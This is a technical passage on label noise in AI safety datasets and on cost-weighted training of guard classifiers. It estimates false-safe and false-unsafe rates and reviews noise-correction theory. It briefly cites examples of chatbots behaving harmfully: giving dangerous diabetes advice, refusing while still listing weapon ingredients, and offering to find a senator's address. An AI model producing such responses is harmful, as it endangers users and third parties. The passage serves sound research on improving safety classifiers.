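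The annotators also found 189 errors among the 1,000 labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged. Zhu and colleagues report that the algorithm detected 69% of the errors in this sample, or 415 of 604. Flagged labels made up half of the sample but only about 5% of the full dataset. Scaled to the full dataset, the results imply that about 20% of the labels are wrong and that the algorithm finds only a tenth of the errors.

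A second check gave much better results. One person, aided by explanations from ChatGPT, labelled 200 random items from each of three datasets. By these labels, cleaning raised accuracy from 89.3% to 95.9% for BeaverTails, from 91.5% to 96.6% for SafeRLHF, and from 91.0% to 95.3% for Civil Comments. The Civil Comments figures imply that 9% of the original labels were wrong rather than 20%, and that nearly all the corrections were right rather than fewer than half.

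The two checks can't both be accurate. Small samples may explain some of the gap, ChatGPT's explanations may have influenced the second reviewer, and the reviewers may have defined toxicity differently. Only the second check covers BeaverTails. It puts the overall error rate at 10.7%, slightly below the range of 11.1% to 15.4% implied by the estimated rates. Zhu and colleagues don't divide these errors into false-safe and false-unsafe, so the finding that BeaverTails annotators erred more often towards "unsafe" comes only from the algorithm's estimates.

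The flags are more useful as a guide for human reviewers than as automatic corrections. At the rates in the first check, a reviewer finds one error in every 2.4 flagged labels and one in every 5.3 unflagged labels.

### Gains from cleaning

Zhu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify texts using either the original or the cleaned labels. On BeaverTails, cleaning raised BERT's accuracy from 88.4% to 92.1%. But each model was tested on the same kind of label it was trained on, and cleaned labels are easier to predict because the algorithm has made them agree with the labels of similar texts. On test items where the original and cleaned labels matched, BERT's accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%, and GPT-2's rose from 90.3% to 91.3%.

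The largest improvement was for severe toxicity, where BERT's F1 score on the matching test items rose from 8% to 27%. Llama 2, a larger model trained to pick the more harmful conversation in each Harmless pair, improved from 70.2% to 72.2% on matching items.

The most informative test used the 2,000 comments that people had rechecked. Cleaning raised BERT's F1 score from 47% to 54% and GPT-2's from 41% to 55%, even though the same people had rejected most of the corrections. Cleaning may work partly like a lower threshold for flagging comments. Of every 1,000 labels it changes, 903 go from non-toxic to toxic, so the trained model flags more comments. If the original model flagged too few, this would raise the F1 score even if many of the new labels were wrong. Lowering the original model's threshold might have had a similar effect, but Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison, or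 separate figures for missed harms and false alarms.

### A score that ignores the direction of errors

Zhu and colleagues summarise each dataset in a single "data credibility" score, which measures how far the transition matrix is from that of a dataset with no errors. With two labels, it comes to:

credibility = 1 − √((*a*² + *b*²)/2)

A dataset with no errors scores 1, and one with every label reversed scores 0. Zhu and colleagues multiply this score by 100. For BeaverTails, *a*² + *b*² is 0.0360. Half of that is 0.0180, and its square root is 0.134, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.134) = 86.6.

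The formula treats *a* and *b* the same way. If BeaverTails had a false-safe rate of 15.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 11.1%, it would still score 86.6. The score also does not depend on how common unsafe content is. Because the formula squares the rates, it gives lower scores to datasets whose errors are mostly of one kind. Two rates of 10% give a score of 90, but rates of 0% and 20% give 85.9, regardless of which type of error has the higher rate.

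Cleaning raised the BeaverTails score from 86.6 to 92.4, but this is weak evidence that the labels improved. The algorithm changes labels that differ from those of similar texts, then estimates the new error rates from how often similar texts still have different labels. These changes will therefore tend to raise the score even when they are wrong.

### Adding costs to the score

A developer who thinks that false-safe labels do more damage could replace the credibility score with an expected cost. If a false-unsafe label costs 1 and a false-safe label costs *r*, the average cost per label is

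*πra* + (1 − *π*)*b*

With *r* = 10 and equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, BeaverTails has a weighted error of 0.5 × (10 × 0.111 + 0.154), or about 0.63. Swapping *a* and *b* raises it to 0.83, an increase of 31%. A developer who wants to avoid missed harms would have good reason to prefer the original dataset, but the credibility score does not reflect this difference.

Weighting the two kinds of error differently can also change which dataset looks better. Civil Comments has a credibility score of 77.0 for its identity attack labels and 74.3 for its sexually explicit ones. Taking the estimated rates at face value, though, the sexually explicit labels have a lower false-safe rate (12.7% compared with 17.9%). If safe and unsafe examples are equally common, the sexually explicit labels have the lower weighted error once *r* is above about 1.35. A developer with *r* = 10 who relied on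 the credibility score would choose the identity attack labels, which have the higher weighted error.

However, a cost-weighted score depends on the share of unsafe texts as well as on *r*. If 1% of texts were unsafe, the BeaverTails error rates would give a score of 0.16 at *r* = 10, and swapping the false-safe and false-unsafe rates would lower it to 0.13. Each false-safe label would count ten times as much as a false-unsafe one, but there would be too few of them to make up most of the total. The swap makes no difference when the share of unsafe texts is 1/(1 + *r*), or about 9% at *r* = 10.

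A more serious problem is that a cost-weighted score can reward useless labels. The table assumes equal classes and *r* = 10.

| Labels | Credibility | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails with *a* and *b* swapped | 86.6 | 0.83 |
| Random | 50.0 | 2.75 |
| Everything "unsafe" | 29.3 | 0.50 |
| Everything "safe" | 29.3 | 5.00 |

By expected cost, marking every text as unsafe is better than using the BeaverTails labels. That might make sense as a policy for blocking content if *r* really were 10, but a guard can't learn to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones if every training label is the same. Blocking policies and training labels therefore need different measures.

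The calculation also applies *r*, which compares model errors, to label errors. This is right only if every wrong label causes the same number of model errors, which is unlikely.

Reporting *a* and *b* separately avoids most of these problems. Readers can use both rates and the share of unsafe content to calculate the weighted error for their own *r*, but they can't recover the two rates from a single score. Developers also need both rates to correct for label noise during training. A weighted error score can still be useful for comparing datasets if its publisher states the assumed *r* and the share of unsafe content.

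Estimating the false-safe and false-unsafe rates separately requires larger samples, though. Reviewers would have to check nearly 500 truly safe items and as many truly unsafe ones for a difference as small as the one in BeaverTails to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. The 200 items that Zhu and colleagues had checked are enough to estimate a rough overall error rate, but not to tell which error is more common.

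### When "safer" is read as "safe"

Some of the highest error rates come from using a label to answer a question annotators were never asked. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted preference pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They started with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection of human preferences, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge every response.

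The model judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. In HH-RLHF it judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs that met their requirement, which left 10,931 of 92,840. Their figures also show how the rest were divided:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
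| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, so a chosen response can be harmful if the other is worse. The table shows that only 0.3% of the pairs have an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. It therefore doesn't support Kumar and colleagues' claim, as a general description, that this use of "chosen" effectively inverts the safety labels. In most of the other pairs, both responses are unsafe, and the annotators may well have ranked them correctly. The ranking becomes a false-safe label only when a developer treats the chosen response as safe, for example by training a model to imitate it.

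In HH-RLHF, according to Kumar and colleagues, the rejected response is the less helpful one, not the less safe one. In one pair, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. A developer who reads "rejected" as "unsafe" would give the refusal a false-unsafe label. This mistake produces mainly false-unsafe labels in HH-RLHF but mainly false-safe labels in the other dataset, so no single weighting would suit both.

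The 82.2% figure is a share of the chosen responses, not the false-safe rate *a*. If "chosen" stands for safe and "rejected" for unsafe, about 46% of the truly unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF have a safe label (*a*), and about 11% of the truly safe ones have an unsafe label (*b*). In HH-RLHF, *a* is about 34% and *b* about 48%. Except for the 11%, these rates are far higher than Zhu and colleagues' estimates for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, where each response has its own label.

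All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Kumar and Yadav's team tested it on 200 responses from trained models, 100 that it had judged safe and 100 that it had judged unsafe. Two of the authors labelled the same responses without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had judged the response safe and the authors considered it unsafe. Three other models agreed with the authors on 82% to 91% of the responses, so a different judge could have given noticeably different results.

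The filtered dataset probably has the same bias. If 13% of GPT-4o-mini's "safe" verdicts were also wrong on the training data, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses would be harmful, while about 110 rejected responses would be safe. The true numbers could be quite different, because the test responses came from other sources. But an automated judge that rarely labels safe responses as harmful can still leave many harmful responses labeled as safe in the data it filters.

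If each response has its own safety label, developers don't need a new judge to avoid mistaking the less harmful of two responses for a safe one. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes a rule for SafeRLHF, which has such labels. The rule drops a pair if both responses have the same label. If the labels differ, it uses the unsafe response as an example of harm and the safe one as its correction. Any errors in the individual labels remain.

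### Relabelling borderline prompts

*Paved with True Intents* relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. Of these prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, 12.3% changed from harmful to safe, and 72.5% kept their original label. All three figures are shares of the full relabelled set and add up to 100%, though the paper's wording could suggest that the first is a share of only the prompts originally marked safe.

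So they aren't estimates of *a* and *b*. If half the original labels were "safe" and the new labels were all correct, the false-safe rate would be about 29% and the false-unsafe rate about 26%. False-safe labels would then be slightly more common than false-unsafe ones.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so neither figure applies to WildGuardMix as a whole. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and kept prompts from the rest if their average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. Most of these were adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, for example as part of a story. The labels of 18.7% of the adversarial prompts changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. Disguises therefore seem to produce false-safe labels in particular, as one would expect if they sometimes fooled the person or model that assigned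 the original label.

The new labels are also uncertain. Six students each labelled about 320 prompts, and 225 prompts had more than one annotator. After the researchers reduced the four-point scale to safe or harmful, agreement between annotators was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, the annotators agreed with one another on roughly 78% of prompts, only slightly more often than they agreed with the original labels.

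Still, the new labels seem a little better for training. With the same prompts and training method, replacing the original labels raised the average F1 score on separate tests from 0.800 to 0.811. Such a small gain from changing more than a quarter of the labels suggests that many of these prompts have no clearly correct label.

A disputed label may also reflect a different set of rules. In one example from *CourtGuard*, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the original dataset labels the answer safe. *CourtGuard* counts that label as false-safe because the policy it applies forbids false information that could harm the public. An annotator whose instructions covered only crime, hate and violence could reasonably have called the same answer safe.

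### Refusals that are never labelled harmful

A dataset can also mislead a model when every label in it is correct. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. All 10,651 refusals among them are labelled harmless. In GR-Train, the training data for the guard GuardReasoner, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labelled harmful.

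Most of these labels are probably right, since a plain refusal is harmless. But a response can refuse and still cause harm, for example by saying "I can't help you make a weapon" and then listing the ingredients. WildGuardMix would contain about 60 such responses if they were as common there as in GR-Train. Either they are missing from the data or they have false-safe labels, and we can't tell which by counting labels.

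Feng and colleagues trace the pattern to how developers usually collect responses. Harmless examples come from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful examples come from models without it, which tend to comply. A guard trained on these examples could learn that an apology means a response is safe, whatever follows it. *Aegis2.0* adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses, some of which explain the danger or suggest an alternative instead of just refusing. These additions make wording a less reliable clue to the label, but they don't supply the missing harmful refusals.

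If harmful refusals are missing from a dataset, the rates *a* and *b* could both be zero and the credibility score a perfect 100. An algorithm that compares similar texts could even make the problem worse. In GR-Train, the 114 refusals labelled harmful probably resemble many of the 19,636 labelled harmless, so the algorithm might flag as errors the few labels that train a guard model to detect harm in a response that contains an apology.

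## How label noise changes the right weight

A developer can have two unrelated reasons for weighting unsafe labels differently from safe ones. First, a missed harm may be worse than a false alarm, which would matter even if every label were right. Second, annotators may make one kind of mistake more often than the other, which would matter even if missed harms and false alarms were equally bad. The cost ratio *r* describes the first, and the error rates *a* and *b* describe the second. A training loss has only one weight for each label, so that weight has to account for both.

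Most theory about label noise ignores the possibility that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey chapter, covers only the loss that counts every mistake equally. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out the right weight when one kind of mistake is worse and the label error rates also differ. They assume class-conditional noise, so *a* and *b* are the same for every text.

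### The corrected weight

Rearranging the earlier formula for *q*, a text's probability of carrying an unsafe label, shows how it depends on *p*, the text's probability of being truly harmful:

*q* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

*q* rises linearly with *p*, from *b* for a text that is certainly harmless to 1 − *a* for one that is certainly harmful, provided *a* + *b* is below 1. If the sum were exactly 1, every text would have the same chance of an unsafe label, so the labels would contain no information.

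With correct labels, the developer wants to flag texts whose *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). Putting that threshold into the formula gives the matching cut-off for *q*, which Natarajan and colleagues call α\*:

α\* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/(1 + *r*)

A guard that has learned *q* perfectly makes the right decisions if it flags texts with *q* above α\*. The developer can get the same decisions with a cut-off of 50% by giving each safe-labelled example a weight of α\* and each unsafe-labelled example a weight of 1 − α\*. Only the ratio of the two weights matters:

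(1 − α\*)/α\* = [*r*(1 − *b*) + *a*]/(1 − *a* + *rb*)

Without noise, this ratio is *r*. The table shows how noise changes it when *r* = 10. In every row but the first, *a* and *b* add up to 26.5%.

| Labels | *a* | *b* | α\* | Weight on unsafe labels relative to safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 10 |
| BeaverTails | 11.1% | 15.4% | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| BeaverTails with *a* and *b* swapped | 15.4% | 11.1% | 0.18 | 4.6 |
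| Only false-safe errors | 26.5% | 0 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Only false-unsafe errors | 0 | 26.5% | 0.33 | 2 |

If Zhu and colleagues' estimates for BeaverTails are right, a developer with *r* = 10 should give unsafe labels only 3.5 times the weight of safe ones.

Counting labels shows where the 3.5 comes from. Among 1,100 texts that sit exactly on the threshold for *r* = 10, 100 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless. With correct labels, there are ten safe labels for each unsafe one, so a weight of 10 balances them. With the BeaverTails rates, about 89 of the harmful texts and 154 of the harmless ones get unsafe labels. That makes 243 unsafe labels and 857 safe ones, so the balancing weight is 857/243, or about 3.5.

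A developer who moves the threshold instead of changing the training data needs the same correction. The threshold should be α\*, or 22%, instead of the 9% that *r* = 10 would normally imply. At 9%, the guard would flag everything, because *q* is never lower than *b*, which is 15.4%.

The theorem also helps in choosing between guards when the test labels are noisy. For any guard, the α\*-weighted error on noisy labels equals the cost-weighted error on true labels multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every guard, so the guard with the lower α\*-weighted error also has the lower true cost.

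Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, and a guard misses 15 of the harmful ones and flags 50 of the harmless ones. At *r* = 10, its true weighted error is 10 × 15 + 50 = 200, while a guard that flags everything has a weighted error of 500. If the test labels have the BeaverTails error rates, the first guard appears to miss about 83 harmful texts and raise 96 false alarms, and the second appears to raise about 479 false alarms. The second guard's measured weighted error is therefore about 479 at any weight. The first guard's is about 922 with a weight of 10, which makes it look worse than flagging everything, but about 388 with a weight of 3.5, which ranks the two guards correctly.

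### When noise raises the weight and when it lowers it

It might seem that false-safe labels in the data are a reason to weight unsafe labels by more than *r*. The formula supports this only when

*a* > *rb*

Among texts on the threshold, there are *r* harmless texts for every harmful one. If *a* is the false-safe rate and *b* the false-unsafe rate, annotators produce an average of *a* false-safe labels and *rb* false-unsafe labels per harmful text. When *a* is larger than *rb*, borderline texts have too few unsafe labels, so each should count for more, and when *rb* is larger, each should count for less. At *r* = 10, a weight above 10 is justified only if the false-safe rate is more than ten times the false-unsafe rate, but in BeaverTails the false-safe rate is the lower of the two.

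Label noise moves the right weight away from *r* and towards *a*/*b*, which is about 0.7 for BeaverTails, so it can also raise a low weight. In the earlier example, half the dataset was unsafe and one in 1,000 real requests was harmful. A developer with *r* = 100 needed a weight of about 0.1 without noise. With the BeaverTails error rates, the weight should be about 0.22.

The right weight also has an upper limit. As *r* grows, the weight approaches (1 − *b*)/*b*, which is about 5.5 for BeaverTails. The next table shows the cost ratio implied by different weights.

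| Weight on unsafe labels | Effective cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 57 |
| 5.5 or more | The guard flags everything |

The weights developers choose can therefore have quite a different effect from the one they intend. A weight of 5 looks moderate, but with these labels it makes a missed harm count 57 times as much as a false alarm. A real guard trained with a weight of 10 probably wouldn't flag everything, because annotators are unlikely to mark 15.4% of knitting patterns as unsafe. But it could flag everything on any subject where annotators do make that many mistakes.

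A large *r* also makes the false-unsafe rate the more important one to measure. At *r* = 10, a one-point rise in *b* raises α\* by 0.91 points, while a one-point rise in *a* lowers it by 0.09 points. If the true rates are those of BeaverTails and the developer's estimate of *b* is three points too low, the resulting weight gives an effective *r* of about 18 instead of 10. If the estimate is three points too high, the effective *r* is about 7. Three-point errors in the estimate of *a* leave the effective *r* between 9.6 and 10.5. So a developer who worries mainly about missed harms and spends the whole review budget looking for false-safe labels may still get the weight badly wrong.

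### Correcting the loss instead

Natarajan and colleagues also give a method that keeps cost and noise apart. Let *L*ᵤ be the loss a text would have with an unsafe label and *L*ₛ the loss it would have with a safe one. The corrected losses are:

- for a text labelled unsafe, [(1 − *b*)*L*ᵤ − *aL*ₛ]/(1 − *a* − *b*)
- for a text labelled safe, [(1 − *a*)*L*ₛ − *bL*ᵤ]/(1 − *a* − *b*)

The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random labelling errors equals the loss the text would have with its true label. To weight the two kinds of error differently, the developer multiplies *L*ᵤ by *r* before applying the correction, so *r* stays at 10 whatever the error rates are.

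Suppose a guard gives a harmful text a 90% probability of being unsafe, and *r* is 1. The ordinary loss is 0.11 with an unsafe label and 2.30 with a safe one. With the BeaverTails rates, the corrected losses are −0.23 and 2.76. The text gets an unsafe label 88.9% of the time and a safe one 11.1% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

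The average stays right as the noise increases, but the individual losses become extreme. If *a* and *b* are both 45%, the corrected losses for the same text are −9.8 and 12.2. They still average 0.11, but the variance is about 135 times as high as with the BeaverTails rates, so the developer would need about 135 times as many examples to estimate the average equally well. This happens because the divisor 1 − *a* − *b* approaches zero as *a* + *b* approaches 1. The α\* method has the same problem, because the same divisor appears in its performance guarantee.

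Another difficulty is that the guarantee assumes a bounded loss, while cross-entropy has no upper bound. If a large network memorises an unsafe label and the probability it assigns to that label approaches 100%, *L*ₛ grows without limit, and the corrected loss becomes negative and falls without limit. Training could then reward memorising labels, including wrong ones.

Natarajan and colleagues reversed labels at random in seven small datasets, including medical diagnoses and spam filtering, and measured accuracy on the true labels. When they reversed 30% of positive labels and 10% of negative ones, the corrected loss beat ordinary logistic regression on six of the seven datasets, raising accuracy on the spam data from 72.4% to 89.3%. The correction was less reliable when they reversed 40% of both. It helped on four datasets but lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 57.0% on the heart disease data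 and from 76.3% to 63.5% on a set of image data.

Weighted logistic regression did less well in the test with unequal rates. It clearly beat the unweighted version on only three datasets and gave exactly the same accuracy on three others. The researchers chose the weights by cross-validation on noisy labels instead of calculating them from α\*. This may have favoured weights that best predict the noisy labels. None of the experiments used a cost ratio like 10, so they are weak evidence about how either method would work on a safety dataset.

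Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, propose a correction that avoids negative losses. It multiplies the loss on each example by the probability that its label would be the true one, divided by the probability that annotators would assign it. This weight is *p*/*q* for an unsafe label and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) for a safe label. With the BeaverTails rates, a text with *q* = 20% has a *p* of about 6%, so an unsafe label on it gets a weight of 0.31 and a safe label gets 1.17. The method therefore gives less weight to labels that are unlikely for their text, and the developer can still multiply the loss on unsafe labels by *r*. But it needs a good estimate of *q* for every text, as well as *a* and *b*.

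### Which measures survive noise

Some measures of performance need no correction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful texts that a guard catches and the share of harmless texts that it passes. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that the guard with the best balanced accuracy on noisy labels also has the best balanced accuracy on true ones. Balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, changes only in scale:

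noisy balanced error = (1 − *s*) × true balanced error + *s*/2

Here *s* is the share of safe labels that are wrong plus the share of unsafe labels that are wrong. In an evenly split dataset with the BeaverTails rates, *s* is about 0.26. This noise makes a guard's true balanced error of 10% appear to be 21%, and a true error of 20% appear to be 28%. The better guard still ranks first.

To maximise balanced accuracy, a guard should flag texts whose probability of harm is above the dataset's average. Label noise changes that average by the same formula as it changes each text's probability, so the same texts remain above it.

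Menon and colleagues tested this by reversing 20% of positive labels and 40% of negative ones. Balanced error rose only from 3.6% to 4.1% on a task with handwritten digits, but from 6.9% to 10.5% on the spam data. Noise can therefore still raise error when data is limited, even if it doesn't move the best cut-off. Correcting for noise unnecessarily can raise it further. When Natarajan and colleagues reversed 40% of both labels, the corrected loss had lower balanced accuracy than ordinary logistic regression on all seven datasets.

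The drawback of balanced accuracy is that the developer doesn't choose the cost ratio *r*. It equals the number of harmless texts divided by the number of harmful ones, so it is 1 in an evenly split dataset and 10 in a dataset where one text in 11 is harmful. Menon and colleagues also show that a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate keeps this immunity to label noise for all error rates and class proportions only if it weights the two equally.

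Minimizing cost-weighted error on noisy labels can lead to the wrong decision even when annotators mislabel positives and negatives at the same rate. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019) gives an example in which every item has a 20% chance of being positive, a missed positive has three times the weight of a false positive, and annotators reverse 30% of all labels. With these weights, the threshold for treating an item as positive is 25%, so the right decision is to treat every item as negative. But the probability that an item is labeled positive is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%, so a model trained on the noisy labels would treat every item as positive. This makes the expected weighted error a third higher. Raising the threshold to α\* = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 40%, restores the right decision.

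A developer therefore has to adjust the weight even when *a* and *b* are about equal, unless *r* = 1. If both are 10% and *r* = 10, for example, the weight should be about 4.8 instead of 10.

Tripathi and Hemachandra describe one exception, but it can't hold in general. They say that linear classifiers trained with a weighted squared loss keep the same optimum when the label error rates are equal, so nobody needs to know the rates. Suppose the inputs carry no information about the label, as when every item has the same 20% chance of being positive. The best linear classifier then gives every item the same score, which by their own formula is negative with clean labels and positive with noisy ones.

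A guard's ranking of texts is more robust to label noise. Because *q* rises with *p*, a guard that has learned *q* perfectly ranks texts by harmfulness in the same order as it would without class-conditional noise. Menon and colleagues prove that the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, is immune to this noise in the same way as balanced accuracy. A developer can therefore get a good ranking from labels with this kind of noise without any correction, and *a* and *b* matter only for choosing the threshold.

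### When nobody knows the error rates

Developers rarely know *a* and *b*. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, an extended version of a 2013 paper by Scott, Blanchard and Handy, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) showed that noisy labels alone are enough to work them out under two conditions. The share of safe labels that are wrong and the share of unsafe labels that are wrong must add up to less than 1. The two classes must also be "mutually irreducible", meaning neither is partly a copy of the other. In practice, the data must include some kinds of text that are almost never harmful and some that almost always are.

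If both conditions hold, a developer can estimate the rates from a model that predicts the noisy labels well. A certainly harmless text has *q* = *b*, so the model's lowest predicted probability is an estimate of *b*. Its highest is an estimate of 1 − *a*. Liu and Tao arrived at this method independently of Menon and colleagues.

The second condition is necessary because noise and real ambiguity can look the same. Suppose *a* is 11.1% and the lowest *q* in a dataset is 15.4%. It could be that *b* is 15.4% and some texts are certainly harmless, or that *b* is only 10% and even the most innocent texts have a 7% chance of being harmful. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. Blanchard and colleagues show that assuming mutual irreducibility amounts to choosing the explanation with the most noise.

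That choice biases the estimate of *b* upward when a safety dataset consists entirely of questions about dangerous subjects, none of which is certainly harmless. The method will attribute some of the real ambiguity to annotator error, and the weight on unsafe labels will be too low. In the example, if *b* is really 10%, a developer aiming for *r* = 10 would get an effective *r* of about 5.5 and miss more harm than intended. Adding some plainly harmless texts would help only if annotators mislabelled them as often as the difficult ones.

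The method also depends on a model's two most extreme predictions, which are often its least reliable. Menon and colleagues warn that a model that is too simple can give probabilities close to 1 whatever the noise, and they suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum. Guard models tend to be overconfident. If one gave a harmless text a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a developer would conclude that *b* is at most 0.1%, even if annotators had mislabelled 15% of such texts. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) also criticises existing estimators because one bad prediction can spoil the result. It proposes selecting a group of examples that meets a minimum size and has as few contrary labels as possible, and it gives an error guarantee for finite samples.

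Tests of estimated noise rates are encouraging, but they were easy to pass because they counted all errors equally. With 20% of positive labels and 40% of negative ones reversed, Menon and colleagues got an error rate of 10.8% on the spam data using estimated rates and 10.3% using the true ones. Natarajan and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithms wrong rates and found that accuracy usually changed little. When errors count equally (*r* = 1), the corrected cut-off is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2. This depends only on the difference between the rates, so overestimating both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. At *r* = 10, overestimating both by ten percentage points raises the cut-off by about eight.

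For a safety dataset, having trusted reviewers relabel a random sample is probably a better way to estimate the rates. It requires reviewers who are more reliable than the original annotators, but not texts that are certain to be harmless or a model with accurate probabilities.

### When errors depend on the content

The formula for α\* holds for a text only when it uses that text's own error rates. Annotators make more mistakes on some texts than on others, so a single weight can't be right for all of them.

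Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse the case where a text's label has the same chance *f* of being wrong whether the text is harmful or harmless, but *f* varies between texts. If *t* is the threshold for true labels, the cut-off for noisy ones should be

*t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*)

When *t* is one half, the second term is zero and the cut-off is right for every text. At any other threshold, the developer has to know *f* for each text. For *r* = 10, the cut-off is about 0.09 + 0.82*f*.

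Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of plainly worded prompts and 30% of disguised ones, and one prompt in five is disguised. The average error rate is then 10%, and a developer who corrects for that average will use a cut-off of about 17%. The guard will flag every disguised prompt, including the harmless ones, because each has at least a 30% chance of an unsafe label. For plain prompts the right cut-off is 13%, so the guard will be too lenient, with an effective *r* of about 6.

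If the developer can tell the groups apart, they can fix this by estimating each group's error rates separately and giving each group its own weight. In this example, unsafe labels should count about 6.6 times as much as safe ones for plain prompts and about twice as much for disguised prompts. Each group then needs its own sample of reviewed labels, which soon becomes expensive if the developer also splits the data by subject and language.

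Some evidence suggests that false-unsafe labels cluster. Ziegler and colleagues trained injury classifiers that scored about three quarters of harmless continuations below 0.2%. If annotators had marked a random 1% of harmless texts as injurious, a classifier that accurately predicted their labels would score every text at least 1%. The low scores therefore suggest that such errors were either very rare or concentrated on particular kinds of text, although the classifiers may instead have been overconfident.

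Balanced accuracy is no longer robust to label noise when annotators' errors depend on the content. The ranking of texts by harmfulness can still be correct, but only under two conditions that Menon and colleagues set out. First, annotators must make the most mistakes on borderline texts and fewer as texts become more clearly harmful or harmless. Second, the gap between the false-safe and false-unsafe rates must not widen as texts become more harmful.

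Disguised requests can violate both conditions. Suppose a request for weapons advice, written as a scene in a novel, has a 95% chance of being harmful, but annotators miss 60% of harmful requests like it and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The request has about a 38% chance of being labelled unsafe. A crude insult with a 60% chance of being harmful, and a 10% labelling error rate in both directions, has a 58% chance of being labelled unsafe. A guard that learns these labels perfectly will rank the insult as more harmful than the weapons request. Any threshold that blocks the request will also block the insult, and applying the same weight to all unsafe labels won't change the order.

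More data doesn't necessarily help. *Label Noise* (2024) proves a lower limit on the errors of any method that learns only from noisy labels. If the labels give almost no information about some fraction of the texts, a two-class model will in the worst case get about half of that fraction wrong, however many examples it trains on. If 4% of prompts use coded language that annotators can't interpret, the model may misjudge about 2% of all prompts for that reason alone.

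The labels can also be worse than uninformative. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every example, not only on average. If annotators mistake a drug dealer's code word for the name of a sweet, they might mark 90% of harmful messages that use it as safe, and overcorrect by marking 15% of harmless ones as unsafe. An unsafe label on such a message would then be evidence that it is harmless. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would reinforce the mistake, so the developer would have to explain the code word and have the messages relabelled.

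## Whether weights and noise corrections work in language models

Weighting unsafe labels is useful only if it changes what the model learns. It does in small models, because they can't fit every example and the weights affect which ones they get wrong. A large neural network can often fit all its training data, including the wrong labels, which leaves no training errors to trade off against each other.

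### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often on new pictures. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of pictures a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. The results were similar when they reversed 5% of the training labels, because the network could still fit every label.

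This undermines an earlier calculation, in which a weight of 5 raised a guard's estimate for ten nearly identical texts from 30% to 68%. The calculation depends on the guard giving all ten texts the same score. A network that memorises each text separately can reproduce each one's training label, right or wrong, at any weight.

A simple case shows why the effect fades. Suppose a guard gives a harmful text a score of +1 and a harmless one a score of −1, and its log-odds of "unsafe" rise linearly with the score. With equal weights, the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" is at 0. Giving the harmful text a weight of 10 moves the boundary to about −1.15 divided by the slope, which is −0.23 for a slope of 5 and −0.02 for a slope of 50. Once the guard classifies both texts correctly, more confidence always lowers the loss, so further training keeps making the slope steeper and the boundary moves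 back towards 0.

L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, so it stops the slope from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. But if a developer relies on L2, the effect of a weight of 10 depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to *r*.

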